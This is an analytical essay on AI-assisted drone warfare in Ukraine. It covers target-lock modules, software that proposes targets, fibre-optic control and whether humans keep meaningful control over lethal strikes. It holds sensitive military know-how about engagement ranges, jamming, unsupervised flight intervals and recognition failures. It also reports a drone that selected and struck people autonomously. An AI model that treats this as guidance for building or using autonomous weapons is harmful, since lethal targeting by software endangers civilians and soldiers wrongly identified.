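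TAF Drones advertises that its Last Mile module can track a stationary target from 500 metres but a moving one from only 150 metres, according to the Kyiv Post. A pilot chasing a truck therefore has to steer by hand until the drone is within 150 metres, possibly well inside the range of a jammer. *Ukraine to Mass-Produce "Last Mile" Smart Drone System*, by Khomenko and Frolova, reports that the module works with daylight, night-vision and thermal cameras.

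The TFL-1 module originally guided a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres of its flight. The version on the Kolibri 10 Advance, which went on sale to Ukrainian units in July 2026, doubles that distance. 24 Канал's *В Україні кодифікували FPV-дрон "Колібрі 10 Advance" з ШІ-модулем TFL-1* (2026) reports that the operator can move the aim point or correct the attack until the link fails, and that the module can recognise objects as small as one square metre, which is smaller than a hatchback or a farm cart.

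A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers 150 metres in about 7 seconds, 500 metres in 23, 1,000 metres in 45 and 2,000 metres in 90. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives that as the top speed of one of The Fourth Law's own drones. The time to reach a moving target also depends on the target's speed and direction.

The unsupervised interval starts when the link fails, so it can be shorter than these times. If a pilot designates a parked truck at 1,000 metres and the link fails at 250, they have about 34 seconds to watch the lock and change their mind, then about 11 seconds when they can do neither. If a hill cuts the link just after designation, nearly all of the 45 seconds are unsupervised.

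VGI-9 and TFL-1 also have a cruise mode, which is easy to confuse with a lock. If jamming interrupts control before the pilot has designated a target, the drone can hold its height, speed and direction until the link returns. If the link never returns, the drone presumably comes down wherever its course and battery take it, with its explosives aboard.

Some modules also adjust the pilot's designation. Mex, the pilot who described hitting a tank at 20 kilometres, said in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that his system had a "memory bank" of objects such as cars and motorcycles. If he placed his mark while still 2 or 3 kilometres away, he said, the system would adjust to the car by itself. His wording is ambiguous, but it suggests that the software moves an imprecise mark to the nearest object it recognises. This helps when the pilot's hand is unsteady or the picture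 is blurred. If two cars are close together, though, the software may choose between them, and the pilot has to notice if it chooses the wrong one.

### Russian drones that finish a human-chosen attack

The Molniya is a Russian fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers first built it in garage workshops, and the state then paid for mass production. Bondar reports that the basic model cost about $300 at first. Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined version in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets.

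Like the Ukrainian modules, the Molniya's terminal guidance follows a target the operator has chosen. It cannot distinguish an armoured vehicle from a bus because the software, Bondar writes, tracks contrast and movement in the image without classifying the target.

Bondar says that all mass-produced Molniyas come with basic AI functions as standard. But in October 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, presented intercepted footage of a lock on a Molniya as a new development. Kohanets reports him as saying that the lock was mainly meant for hitting distant targets after the radio link disappears near the ground, and that this kind of aircraft was difficult to guide in wind. Perhaps the function existed earlier but few crews used it, or it did not work well. Either way, the launch figures do not indicate how many Molniyas finished their attacks on a lock.

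Russia has other drones of this kind. Developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in May 2025, and say that it strikes by itself after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War. (Another Russian drone, the V2U, reportedly selects its own targets.)

Video of a successful strike, Russian or Ukrainian, usually does not show whether the pilot was still steering at the end. In an interview that Bondar cites, an operator of the Russian Lancet said he could switch on a feature called "Ira" in the final phase, which "takes over and does the job". But when the manufacturer publicised a Lancet strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage thought the flight path looked more like a human's steering. Both may be right if operators use the feature in only some strikes.

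### The reported success rates

The most widely used figure comes from CSIS, which reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that these numbers were correct. Their agreement is some evidence, since they included people who see the results every day, but no published record of attacks supports the estimate. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, although the midpoints of its two ranges, 15 and 75 percent, give a fivefold increase.

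The Fourth Law's claims are similar. Azhnyuk told The Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed a rise in success rate from 20 to 80 percent. Elsewhere the company claims its module multiplies the success rate by two to four, or by two to five in Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone final approach autonomy*. The larger multipliers cannot apply to highly skilled FPV pilots, who already succeed in 30 to 50 percent of attacks according to CSIS, because four times 30 percent is more than 100. They are only possible for beginners, or where jamming brings down most drones.

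The 80 percent figure also predates the modules now in use. In July 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official predicted hit rates of around 80 percent for AI-guided FPV drones, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The later figures may mean that the official was right, or a number that was already well known may have influenced later estimates.

Actual counts are rare, and the best known is much less impressive. Velhan cites a pilot in the 412th Nemesis Brigade, call sign Jazz, who reported that TFL-1 succeeded in about half of its first 20 combat uses. That rate is well above the 10 to 20 percent that CSIS gives for ordinary drones, but no better than that of the best manual pilots.

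Soldiers and manufacturers gave Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko mixed accounts of the modules in 2025. A drone manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years said it was raw and gave nearly everyone mediocre results. He said it worked normally on fixed-wing drones flying long distances but had trouble with moving targets, and that crews often could not get a quadcopter close enough to lock on. Ihor Raikov, a platoon commander in the 13th Khartia Brigade, said Russian troops had become so good at hiding that only a person could find and lock onto them. An anonymous operator said he used the modules because it was "better than without it". He thought they were useful behind hills and beyond the horizon but weak against jamming, because a heavily jammed drone never reaches the target area.

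The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones on the battlefield at scale. Its assessment supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because its strongest technical criticisms come from the same manufacturer that Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko interviewed, and the two accounts should count as one source on those points. The judgement about scale also went out of date quickly. By the end of the year, The New York Times was reporting that drones with autonomous functions were in daily combat use, and Raikov's own brigade was flying some of them. Lipa and Bober, who attacked the warehouses at Borysivka, belong to that brigade.

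Some technical complaints persisted into late 2025, when a captain responsible for new technology in the Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-assisted weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. In Velhan's account, an engineer named Tony said that reliable performance was "extremely difficult" to achieve, especially in recognising soldiers on foot without advanced cameras.

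A module that is less accurate than a good pilot can still multiply the number of hits, probably because it keeps working when the link fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skilled pilot hits 60 percent of the time with a working link and never without one, while the module hits 50 percent of the time in either case. If the link fails in one attack in ten, the pilot's overall rate is 54 percent, slightly better than the module's, but if it fails in half of them, the pilot's rate drops to 30 percent. The captain and the companies could therefore both be right, and a success rate from one part of the front may not hold in another.

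Newer data has not settled the matter. When the Kolibri 10 Advance appeared in July 2026, its developers repeated the claim of two to four times, but 24 Канал pointed out that they gave no details of how they had tested it. Amir's report of a strike at 110 kilometres covers only one success, so it does not show how many other drones failed at that range.

### What a hit rate leaves out

A hit may mean that the drone struck the target, that it came down within the "reasonable radius" that Ukrainian forces expect, or that it did the damage the crew wanted. At Borysivka, Lipa's drone struck the right building, but there was no clear sign that it had hurt the Russian team. The attack succeeded by the first definition, but by the third only if the aim was to make the team move.

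The outcome of an attack is often unknown. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA told The Christian Science Monitor that crews could not always confirm strikes visually because of heavy jamming around valuable targets, though he was sure of three destroyed tanks. How a unit counts unknown outcomes can change its success rate more than the technology does. For example, a unit with 10 confirmed hits, 4 confirmed misses and 6 unknown results in 20 attacks has a success rate of 50 percent if it counts the unknowns as misses, 71 percent if it excludes them and 80 percent if it counts them as hits.

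The rate also depends on which flights are counted. If crews often fail to get a quadcopter close enough to lock on, the rate per launch will be much lower than the rate per lock. A company could honestly report the rate per lock, since its module guides the drone only after lock-on, but a commander deciding how many drones to send needs the rate per launch.

Pilots also choose when to use the module, which can skew its record. It will seem more effective than it is if they save it for parked vehicles in the open and steer by hand at soldiers under trees, and less effective if they save it for attacks that would otherwise be hopeless. A fair comparison would assign similar targets at random to drones with and without the module.

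Even a perfectly measured hit rate mainly shows how often drones struck something worth striking. It is a much less reliable measure of how often they struck the object the pilot chose, which matters most for human control. If a lock jumps from one Russian truck to the truck behind it, the drone still destroys a Russian truck, and the unit will probably record a hit.

Data on what the other drones struck is usually missing. CSIS says that crews with these systems can often do with one or two drones what used to take eight or nine. If so, there are far fewer misses. A unit with a 15 percent success rate has nearly six misses for every hit, while one with a 75 percent rate has one miss for every three hits. This is a serious argument that the modules could reduce harm to bystanders. But a manual drone that loses its link often falls out of the sky, possibly in a field well short of the target,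 while a drone with a bad lock keeps flying under power towards whatever it is following. Comparing their safety requires a record of where the failures of each kind came down, not just the number of misses. An army that needs fewer drones per hit may also make more attacks.

### Who benefits from the numbers

The companies have the most obvious interest in promoting their products. DroneXL (2026) notes that the claim of over 70 percent direct hits for the Bumblebee, the drone that Lipa flew, comes from a sales pamphlet. The developers of VGI-9 told Oboronka that many competing teams were rushing unfinished products to the army, and that the failures of those products gave the whole field a bad name. That may well be true, but a company whose own product had a mixed reputation would also have reason to say it.

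Frontline units also have an interest in high figures. Under Ukraine's eBall scheme, confirmed strikes earn them points to spend on more equipment, including the Kolibri 10 Advance, so crews have a good reason to film their hits but not to document their misses. Officials who want foreign investment in Ukrainian drones benefit from high figures too. But a manufacturer who finds the technology disappointing may be selling drones without it, and would then benefit from low figures.

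Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report with the figure of 70 to 80 percent, also suspected that marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Both can be right, because a module can be a real improvement and still be oversold.

The module's rapid spread also does not prove the claims of a two- to fourfold improvement. The Fourth Law says that TFL-1 adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone. At 20 percent, the module pays for itself if it raises the number of hits by a fifth, for example from 30 per hundred attacks to 36. An army would therefore be right to buy hundreds of thousands of modules even if the claims were badly exaggerated. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the modules help considerably when the pilot can reach and recognise a target but is likely to lose the link on the way down.

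### Less flying skill, earlier decisions

A pilot steering an FPV drone by hand has to control its tilt, rotation and power at once, with a delayed picture and possibly under fire. The modules take over the hardest part of this, which explains the short training times that CSIS reported. Oleksandr Soloshchenko, chief engineer of the drone maker General Cherry, partly disagreed. He told Oboronka that using guidance takes additional skills that not all pilots have, and that a partner company had built a simulator to teach them.

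Both descriptions make sense if flying and judging targets are separate skills. The module reduces the need for flying skill, but somebody still has to recognise a vehicle in a poor picture and decide that it is the right one. Under the old system, a beginner had to practise for a long time before hitting anything, and probably spent much of that time learning what things look like from above through a cheap camera. A soldier who can hit a truck after one day of training has had much less of that experience. A commander could make up for this by having someone more senior approve each target, as some Ukrainian units do. Before a mission, a Lyutyi operator receives a 15-to-20-page document about the target and the route from analysts he has never met. An FPV pilot looking for trucks along a road may have only the video and a voice on the radio.

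A pilot using a module also has to decide earlier, choosing a target before the link fails, while a pilot steering by hand can turn away in the last second if the picture is good enough. Locking on from farther away gives the pilot more time to watch the lock but less detail when choosing the target. Whether this helps depends on where the link breaks, which the pilot often cannot know in advance.

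Flying closer before designating a target makes it easier to identify, but every extra second of manual flight raises the risk of losing the drone to jamming. Pilots therefore have a strong incentive to lock on as soon as the software allows and trust that a shape a few pixels long is the vehicle they think it is.

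## Target boxes proposed by software

On some drones, software searches the video for kinds of object it has learned to recognise and draws target boxes around those it proposes as targets. This can help a pilot who cannot make out a distant shape. The pilot then accepts one of the boxes or ignores them all.

Target boxes proposed by software can look much like a guidance module such as The Fourth Law's TFL-1 on screen, because in both cases the dive begins with a coloured frame around a truck. A pilot using TFL-1 has found the truck before the frame appears, whereas software that proposes targets displays the frame first and the pilot decides whether to agree with it. To designate a truck without help, a pilot has to notice it and choose it over everything else in the picture, even if for a bad reason. Accepting a proposed box takes the same small hand movement whether the pilot has studied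 the truck for a minute or barely looked at it.

### Displays that propose targets

On 21 April 2024, Euromaidan Press' *They evolve* (2024) reported on an early example, a test video from Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian group of volunteer engineers. In the video, a green silhouette turned red. According to Militarnyi, the software outlined people in green in a mode labelled PREPARE, and the operator then put the crosshairs on one of them and switched on TRACKING. Green seems to have meant only that the software had detected a person, whoever that person was.

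The company ZIR System sells a recognition kit for many kinds of strike drone. Its developers said the software could recognise seven types of target and find vehicles hidden in woods, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company develops AI for UAVs that automatically detects and strikes targets* (2024). CSIS lists the types as infantry, civilian automobiles, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. The kit can automatically detect a target and lock onto it from a kilometre away, so the pilot's role depends on how the crew uses the kit. The company's stated goal is a drone that finds and attacks targets in a given zone by itself.

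The third display appeared in strike videos from the Azov Corps of Ukraine's National Guard, filmed around Dobropillia, near Pokrovsk. benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) relays the German newspaper Bild's analysis of the videos. Green boxes marked potential targets and purple ones marked "pre-recognized" targets. When the operator approved an attack with the cursor, the target turned red. The software could follow several targets at once, and the operator could rank them. A Ukrainian source who confirmed the footage to Bild said specialists preferred the term "advanced computer vision" to AI.

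It is unclear how many drones now propose targets. *Smart weapons*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, counts 46 AI products on the government's defence marketplace and more than 200 Ukrainian companies making drones with AI, but the products include image stabilisation and terminal guidance as well as recognition. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such functions, with a human still making the final decision.

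Some newer systems designate targets automatically instead of only proposing them. When the target is an air defence position, the software identifies the launcher or radar, designates it and steers the dive, according to the ministry's explanation in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). A person has presumably chosen the position or the type of equipment beforehand, but the software picks the particular object.

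Designers can easily leave out the pilot's approval. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons, points out that existing hardware and software can already find, classify and attack a target without anyone confirming it. According to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026), investigators found readable object-recognition code in the wreckage of the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July. Similar code could instead draw boxes for an operator to accept or reject.

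### What a label can tell the pilot

Recognition software detects an object, classifies it, and then tracks it, and it can go wrong at the first step. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check automatic locks. Ukraine and Russia also put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, which fool both software and people. CSIS reports that software can also identify some decoys that deceive the human eye, but developers have to keep retraining it as the decoys change.

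A correctly labeled vehicle may still be one that nobody should attack, because labels such as "truck" and "minivan" describe only its shape. ZIR's list of target types includes civilian automobiles. A pilot might use that label to avoid attacking a car, or might treat the car as another target.

People are harder still to classify, and Bondar, the CSIS researcher, considers telling soldiers from civilians an unsolved problem. In an interview with Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she described a case in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. She said Ukrainian forces kept a human in the process more for safety than out of ethical concern, because the software still produced too many false positives. The ministry's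 newer examples, launchers and radars, are much easier to identify because few civilian objects look like them.

The Azov Corps says that high-resolution video lets its operators distinguish military targets from civilian traffic, according to UNITED24 Media. It does not claim that the boxes show the difference.

### How boxes shape the choice

With recognition software aboard, the operator "already sees pre-analyzed information", Bondar wrote in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025). A bright frame draws the eye, so the operator is likely to examine the framed truck first and may never examine the rest of the picture. Objects that the software misses or has no category for get no frame, and these might include a child behind a wall or a stretcher party. A pilot could also easily read purple on the Azov display as "confirmed enemy", although recognition may mean only that the object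 matches a type.

Psychologists have measured how such cues affect attention. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target Cueing in Visual Search*, had people look for targets hidden in terrain while a display marked some of the targets. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a reliable but imperfect aid that alerted them to events. When the aid missed an event, these participants responded 59 percent of the time. Participants who never had the aid responded to the same events 97 percent of the time, because they were still watching the instruments themselves.

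Those are errors of omission. The opposite error is following a wrong suggestion, and researchers call excessive trust of both kinds automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the largest military-themed experiment, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to drone crews, but a soldier with a day's training on a recognition system may be in the group with a little knowledge.

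*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to a drone operator's. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, judged whether it showed an enemy or a civilian, and heard a robot's opinion before making a final decision on whether to kill. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second, and their accuracy fell substantially. They were relying on a fading memory, which makes anyone easier to sway. A drone pilot can look at the target again, but this helps less when the link is bad.

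Participants in both experiments formed their own opinion before they heard the advice, but a target box usually appears before the pilot has formed one. *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo et al., 2024) tested whether the order matters by asking people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system misled people more when it came before their own judgement than when it came after. Designers could apply this by hiding the boxes until the pilot has marked an object, but the boxes would then no longer help the pilot find it.

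Speed adds to the problem. According to CEPA, automatic cues can make crews decide faster, especially over a poor link. In June 2025, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared AI decision support with autonomous weapons. According to AIN's summary, they argue that a person using decision support has the last word, but the software has already picked the candidates. As it produces them faster, the person has less time to check each one. In the extreme case, the operator only presses a button to confirm, and the system works much like an autonomous weapon even though the law still treats the decision as human. They describe a tendency, and how far it applies depends on how much time and attention a crew gives each box.

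### How many of the boxes are right

Manufacturers tend to advertise a single figure for accuracy. The designer of the Gadfly, a Russian FPV drone, said its aiming system was 90 percent accurate, according to Shephard Media's *Russia claims to have developed AI-based aiming system for kamikaze drone*. A video showed the system's boxes around moving trucks, objects among trees and other drones in flight. Even if the figure is correct, a pilot cannot assume that nine in ten boxes mark proper targets, because that also depends on what is in front of the camera.

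Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road behind the front and 50 of them are military. The software marks 90 percent of the military vehicles and mistakenly marks 5 percent of the others. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the software can distinguish military vehicles from other vehicles, which a label like "truck" does not do.

| | Vehicles | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 50 | 45 |
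| Civilian | 950 | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 92.5 |

Only 45 of the 92.5 boxes, or about 49 percent, are on military vehicles. The software rarely draws a box on a civilian vehicle, but there are so many civilian vehicles that these mistakes make up more than half of the boxes. Another common measure is the share of all vehicles the software treats correctly, which is about 95 percent. Software that never draws a box would also score 95 percent, because 950 of the 1,000 vehicles are civilian.

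On a track near the front where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same software would draw 450 correct boxes and 25 wrong ones, so about 95 percent of its boxes would be correct. A crew that learned to trust the boxes there could be badly misled on a road full of civilian traffic. This risk matters more now that drones with a target lock can strike far behind the front.

The operator's check can make up for much of this. If the crew on the first road accepts every correct box and rejects nine out of ten wrong ones, about 90 percent of the accepted targets are military. If it rejects only half of the wrong ones, the share falls to about 65 percent, and the rest are civilian vehicles. Automation bias therefore does the most harm where military targets are rare, because the crew has the most wrong boxes to catch there.

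### Help for tired operators

People who watch grainy video for hours miss things because they get tired, and software does not have this problem. CSIS concludes that automatic recognition relieves crews of work they would do badly when tired, stressed or inexperienced, and frees them for harder decisions. It reports that recognition works at an average of about a kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier systems. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) was delighted that the AI could detect a target a kilometre away and put a square on it when the operator might not see it at all.

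In the road example, the software finds 45 of the 50 military vehicles. An exhausted operator working without the software might find 30, and might also mistake some civilian vehicles for military ones. A fair comparison would measure both kinds of error for crews with and without the software, at both the start and end of a long shift.

Boxes could also protect bystanders. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms* describes recognition software that the Ukrainian company DevDroid makes for armed ground robots. One mode alerts the operator when anything in view moves, and another looks for people. An alert like this makes the operator look at a place they might have ignored. If software outlined every person near a truck, the crew might notice a farmer beside it and call off the attack. But a crew could also treat an outlined person as a target,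 so the effect depends heavily on how the crew has learned to respond to the outline.

### When accepting a box is a real choice

An operator can still choose the target when someone else finds it. For example, a commander can point out a tank to a Javelin gunner, who then looks through the sight and agrees or disagrees. Software can also point out targets, provided that the operator looks at each one and makes the same judgment.

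To judge a target box proposed by software, the operator has to look at the object inside it and identify it from the picture, the map, surveillance reports and whatever else they know. They need a reason to attack that object that would still hold if the box disappeared, such as that a reconnaissance crew watched the truck being loaded with shells. They also have to look outside the box for people nearby and for a better target that the software missed. Besides a cancel button, they need enough time to refuse and commanders who accept refusals. AIN reports that studies by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly find that effective control depends on the interface, the operator's training, the difficulty of the task and the time available.

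An operator who meets these conditions can still be wrong, as can a pilot who marks a target unaided, but has a good chance of noticing when the box is on the wrong truck. An army could measure that chance by putting false boxes into training videos and counting how many each operator rejects. An operator who accepts nearly all of them adds very little to the software's choice, even though they press the button every time.

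Instructions can also make operators more likely to accept a box. *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that Ukraine has changed its drone training to count relatively ambiguous targets as threats. If that is right, an operator who is unsure about a box has less reason to reject it.

The box around a soldier a kilometre away is the hardest case. If the operator cannot see what is inside it, accepting it leaves the choice to the software. The operator could instead fly closer and accept the box only after recognising the object. This keeps the choice with the operator but gives up some of the distance that made the software attractive.

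## Control until impact: fibre-optic cables and data links

A pilot who flies a drone closer to identify a target risks losing the radio link before designating it. Controlling the drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable largely removes that risk. The pilot can steer by hand all the way to the target, or let software steer while watching the lock and correcting it.

### How the cable works

The weapon carries a spool of very thin glass fibre, which unwinds behind it and settles on the ground. Pulses of light in the fibre carry the camera's video to the operator and the operator's commands to the weapon. Radio jamming doesn't affect this light, and hills and buildings don't interrupt the picture, so the operator can usually watch it until the weapon hits.

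The TOW missile also trailed a wire, but the wire carried only steering corrections, so the gunner had to see the target from the launcher. An operator who receives live video from the weapon's nose can guide it from behind a hill.

The cable also removes most of the delay, though the camera, the screen and the pilot's reactions still take time. Light travels through 20 kilometres of fibre in about a ten-thousandth of a second, whereas CSIS put the delay for FPV pilots at two to three seconds. As long as the cable is intact, the unsupervised interval is only the last moment before impact, when a correction would come too late to change the weapon's path.

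If the cable breaks, an ordinary fibre-optic drone is useless, as Euromaidan Press notes. The pilot loses the picture and the controls together.

### Missiles on a fibre

The US Army began work on fibre-optic guidance in 1978 and tested an anti-tank missile called FOG-M (Fiber Optic Guided Missile) in 1984, according to *Enhanced Fiber Optic Guided Missile* (1995), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The Pentagon then decided it wanted the missile mainly for use against helicopters. By 1995 the Army had spent more than $440 million on three versions and fielded none. One official told the auditors that the concept was too new to fit into any branch of the Army, and that air defence, artillery and infantry had passed it among themselves.

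A fourth version, EFOG-M, had a range of 15 kilometres. It flew successfully in 1998 and 1999, but the Army stopped funding it in 2002, after about 300 missiles had been produced (Parsch, 2002, *Raytheon MGM-157 EFOGM*). These programmes seem to have ended more because of cost and competing priorities than because of any failure of the fibre.

A Javelin gunner recognises a tank before firing, whereas an EFOG-M crew would have fired towards an area where intelligence reports placed the enemy, and the gunner would then have looked for a target through the missile's camera. At about 100 metres a second, a 15-kilometre flight takes two and a half minutes, but the gunner would have seen the target area only near the end. That view of the target would have been close and recent. However, a missile cannot hover or return, so a gunner who found no suitable target would have had to crash it somewhere.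 This would have put pressure on the gunner to accept a doubtful target, much as a nearly empty battery does to FPV pilots.

GAO also noted that the Army's test plan set minimum figures for range and reloading time but none for how often gunners had to identify the target correctly, which the auditors considered critical to the weapon's effectiveness.

Other countries did put fibre-guided missiles into service. With the fibre-optic versions of Israel's Spike, a gunner can lock on before launch and take cover, as with a Javelin, or keep watching through the missile's camera and switch to another target in flight. France's Akeron MP, in French army service since 2017, offers a similar choice. Its gunner can also fire at a target out of sight and lock on during the flight. The infantry versions of both missiles reach roughly four or five kilometres, so the gunner has well under a minute to use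 the link.

### Software that tracks while the operator watches

A fibre-optic link lets the operator supervise an automatic tracker instead of steering by hand. *Fiber optic track/reaim system* (Gibbons and Powell, 1986), a US Army patent filed eleven years before the first units received the Javelin, describes a missile that works this way. The gunner locks on, fires and takes cover. The tracker follows the target and steers the missile while the gunner watches the video with the tracker's crosshairs on it. If the crosshairs are in the wrong place, the gunner interrupts the tracking, moves them and lets the tracker resume from there.

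The patent gives several reasons why a gunner might need to do this. The target may be briefly hidden or look different from a new angle, or the tracker may drift. The picture at launch may have been too coarse, or an object with sharper contrast may have stood nearby. Researchers still find much the same problems in the best trackers. Gibbons and Powell relied on a person, rather than software, to notice the error and correct it.

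In-flight re-designation makes it easier to correct a wrong lock, but also easier to choose a new target in a hurry. Moving the crosshairs back to the tank after a drift restores the gunner's original decision, while switching to a different vehicle is a new decision that needs as good a reason as the first. Suppose a Spike gunner sees, while the missile is in flight, that the tank he fired at is already burning, and moves the lock to a truck behind it. He may have studied the tank for minutes, but he has only a few seconds to work out whose truck it is and who is standing beside it.

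What happens after a break also depends on where the tracker is. In the patent it is in the launcher and sends steering commands through the fibre, so a break disconnects the missile from both the gunner and the tracker. A tracker aboard the weapon can keep following the target after a break. This makes a hit more likely but brings back the unsupervised interval, in which nobody can stop the attack. A drone that falls when its cable breaks avoids that interval, though it may still hurt somebody.

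Ukrainian modules such as VGI-9 allow similar corrections by radio, for as long as the radio works.

### Fibre-optic drones in Ukraine

In early 2025, about a year after the first videos of Ukrainian drones with a target lock, Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko found that the Ukrainian military, government and manufacturers were putting much more money and effort into fibre. The National Guard's 70 percent figure, which Vivdych reported in September 2026, suggests this preference lasted in at least one part of Ukraine's forces.

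Russia also uses fibre on a large scale. China supplied it with more than 500,000 kilometres in August 2025 alone, according to *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026). That would be enough for 25,000 drones carrying 20 kilometres each, although some of the fibre may have had other uses. Russia depends on these imports because its only optical fibre factory shut down after Ukrainian drones attacked it.

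The range of these drones has grown, but claims about it vary. In 2025 Oleksiy Babenko, director of the drone maker Vyriy, gave the practical limit as 10, 15 or even 20 kilometres. That autumn, Russian military bloggers cited by the Institute for the Study of War claimed 20 or 40 kilometres for fibre-optic versions of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, and 50 to 60 kilometres for FPV drones working with a fibre-optic relay drone. In November 2026, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* reported that Russia had recently stepped up its use of fibre-optic Molniyas and that they could fly up to 30 kilometres. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist, said the first attempts to use them a year earlier had not caught on. The bloggers' 40-kilometre figure may have described a prototype.

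Safronov reports that a Chinese company now sells 70, 80 and 100 kilometre reels of fibre-optic cable in Russia. This suggests that somebody hopes to fly that far on a cable, but not that anyone has done it. A longer reel is heavier, which can make the drone slower and less agile and reduce the amount of explosives it can carry. The cable can also snag on the ground.

Fibre-optic drones still need trained pilots, whereas terminal guidance may reduce that need. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv observed in 2025 that Russian forces still relied largely on radio-controlled drones rather than fibre-optic ones because they lacked trained operators.

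### Why armies use both

Babenko told the Ukrainian news site Militarnyi that fibre could complement drones with target locks but not replace them, because fibre suits short distances and guidance suits long flights. This is mainly because each extra kilometre of fibre adds weight and cost, while a guidance module's weight and cost don't depend on distance.

The Chinese company charges 300 yuan per kilometre, so a 100-kilometre reel costs about $4,500. That is nine times the price of a $500-class drone such as the Vyriy 15, which reportedly hit a target 110 kilometres away with terminal guidance. At that rate, 20 kilometres of fibre would cost about $900, while a TFL-1 module costs $50 to $100. Shorter reels may be cheaper per kilometre, but the module probably still costs less.

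A target-lock module helps mainly when the link drops during the final descent, as it often does on long flights. Euromaidan Press points out that the mission may fail if jamming cuts the link before the pilot can lock on. With a fibre-optic cable, the pilot can fly the drone through the jamming and look for the target on the other side. A commander might therefore send a fibre-optic drone to a heavily jammed trench ten kilometres away, but use a drone with target lock against a truck sixty kilometres behind the front.

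The choice also affects how long a person can control the weapon. Near the front, where soldiers of both armies and the remaining civilians may be close together, a fibre lets the pilot examine the target until impact. Far behind the front, where civilian traffic is heavier, the pilot is more likely to rely on a lock that nobody can correct after the link fails.

### Radio links over long distances

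Armies are also extending radio links far beyond the reach of a cable. Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones originally flew to coordinates set before launch, so nobody could respond to what was there when they arrived. By October 2025 Russia had versions with a camera and a radio link. Footage published that month reportedly showed one hitting a moving locomotive in Ukraine's Chernihiv region. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Beskrestnov put the link's range at up to 200 kilometres and considered Russia's use of it still limited.

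*'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes Russian attacks on Kyiv with long-range drones that carry cameras and form mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others.

Satellites can also carry the link, but Russia has no network of modern low-orbit satellites for fast internet. It has tested a drone with a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. The video and the pilot's commands each have to travel up to the satellite and down again, which adds about half a second in total even if the equipment causes no delay.

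A live link lets an operator hundreds of kilometres away aim at a moving train. The operator could also turn the drone away from a passenger train if they recognise it in time and want to spare it.

### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said the bridge was part of a supply route for Serbian forces in Kosovo. While the first bomb was in flight, a five-carriage passenger train came onto the bridge, and the bomb hit the train. The crew then launched a second bomb, which also hit the train. At least ten people died, according to a committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

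The committee's report calls the bombs laser-guided, but it also quotes an American official who described one as electro-optically guided, meaning it used a camera. Amnesty International's *NATO/Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cites press reports that identified the weapon as an AGM-130, which a crew member can steer by video as it nears the target. This fits the account of General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, who described the pilot staring at an aim point on a five-inch screen. Clark said the train appeared with less than a second to go, too late to divert the bomb.

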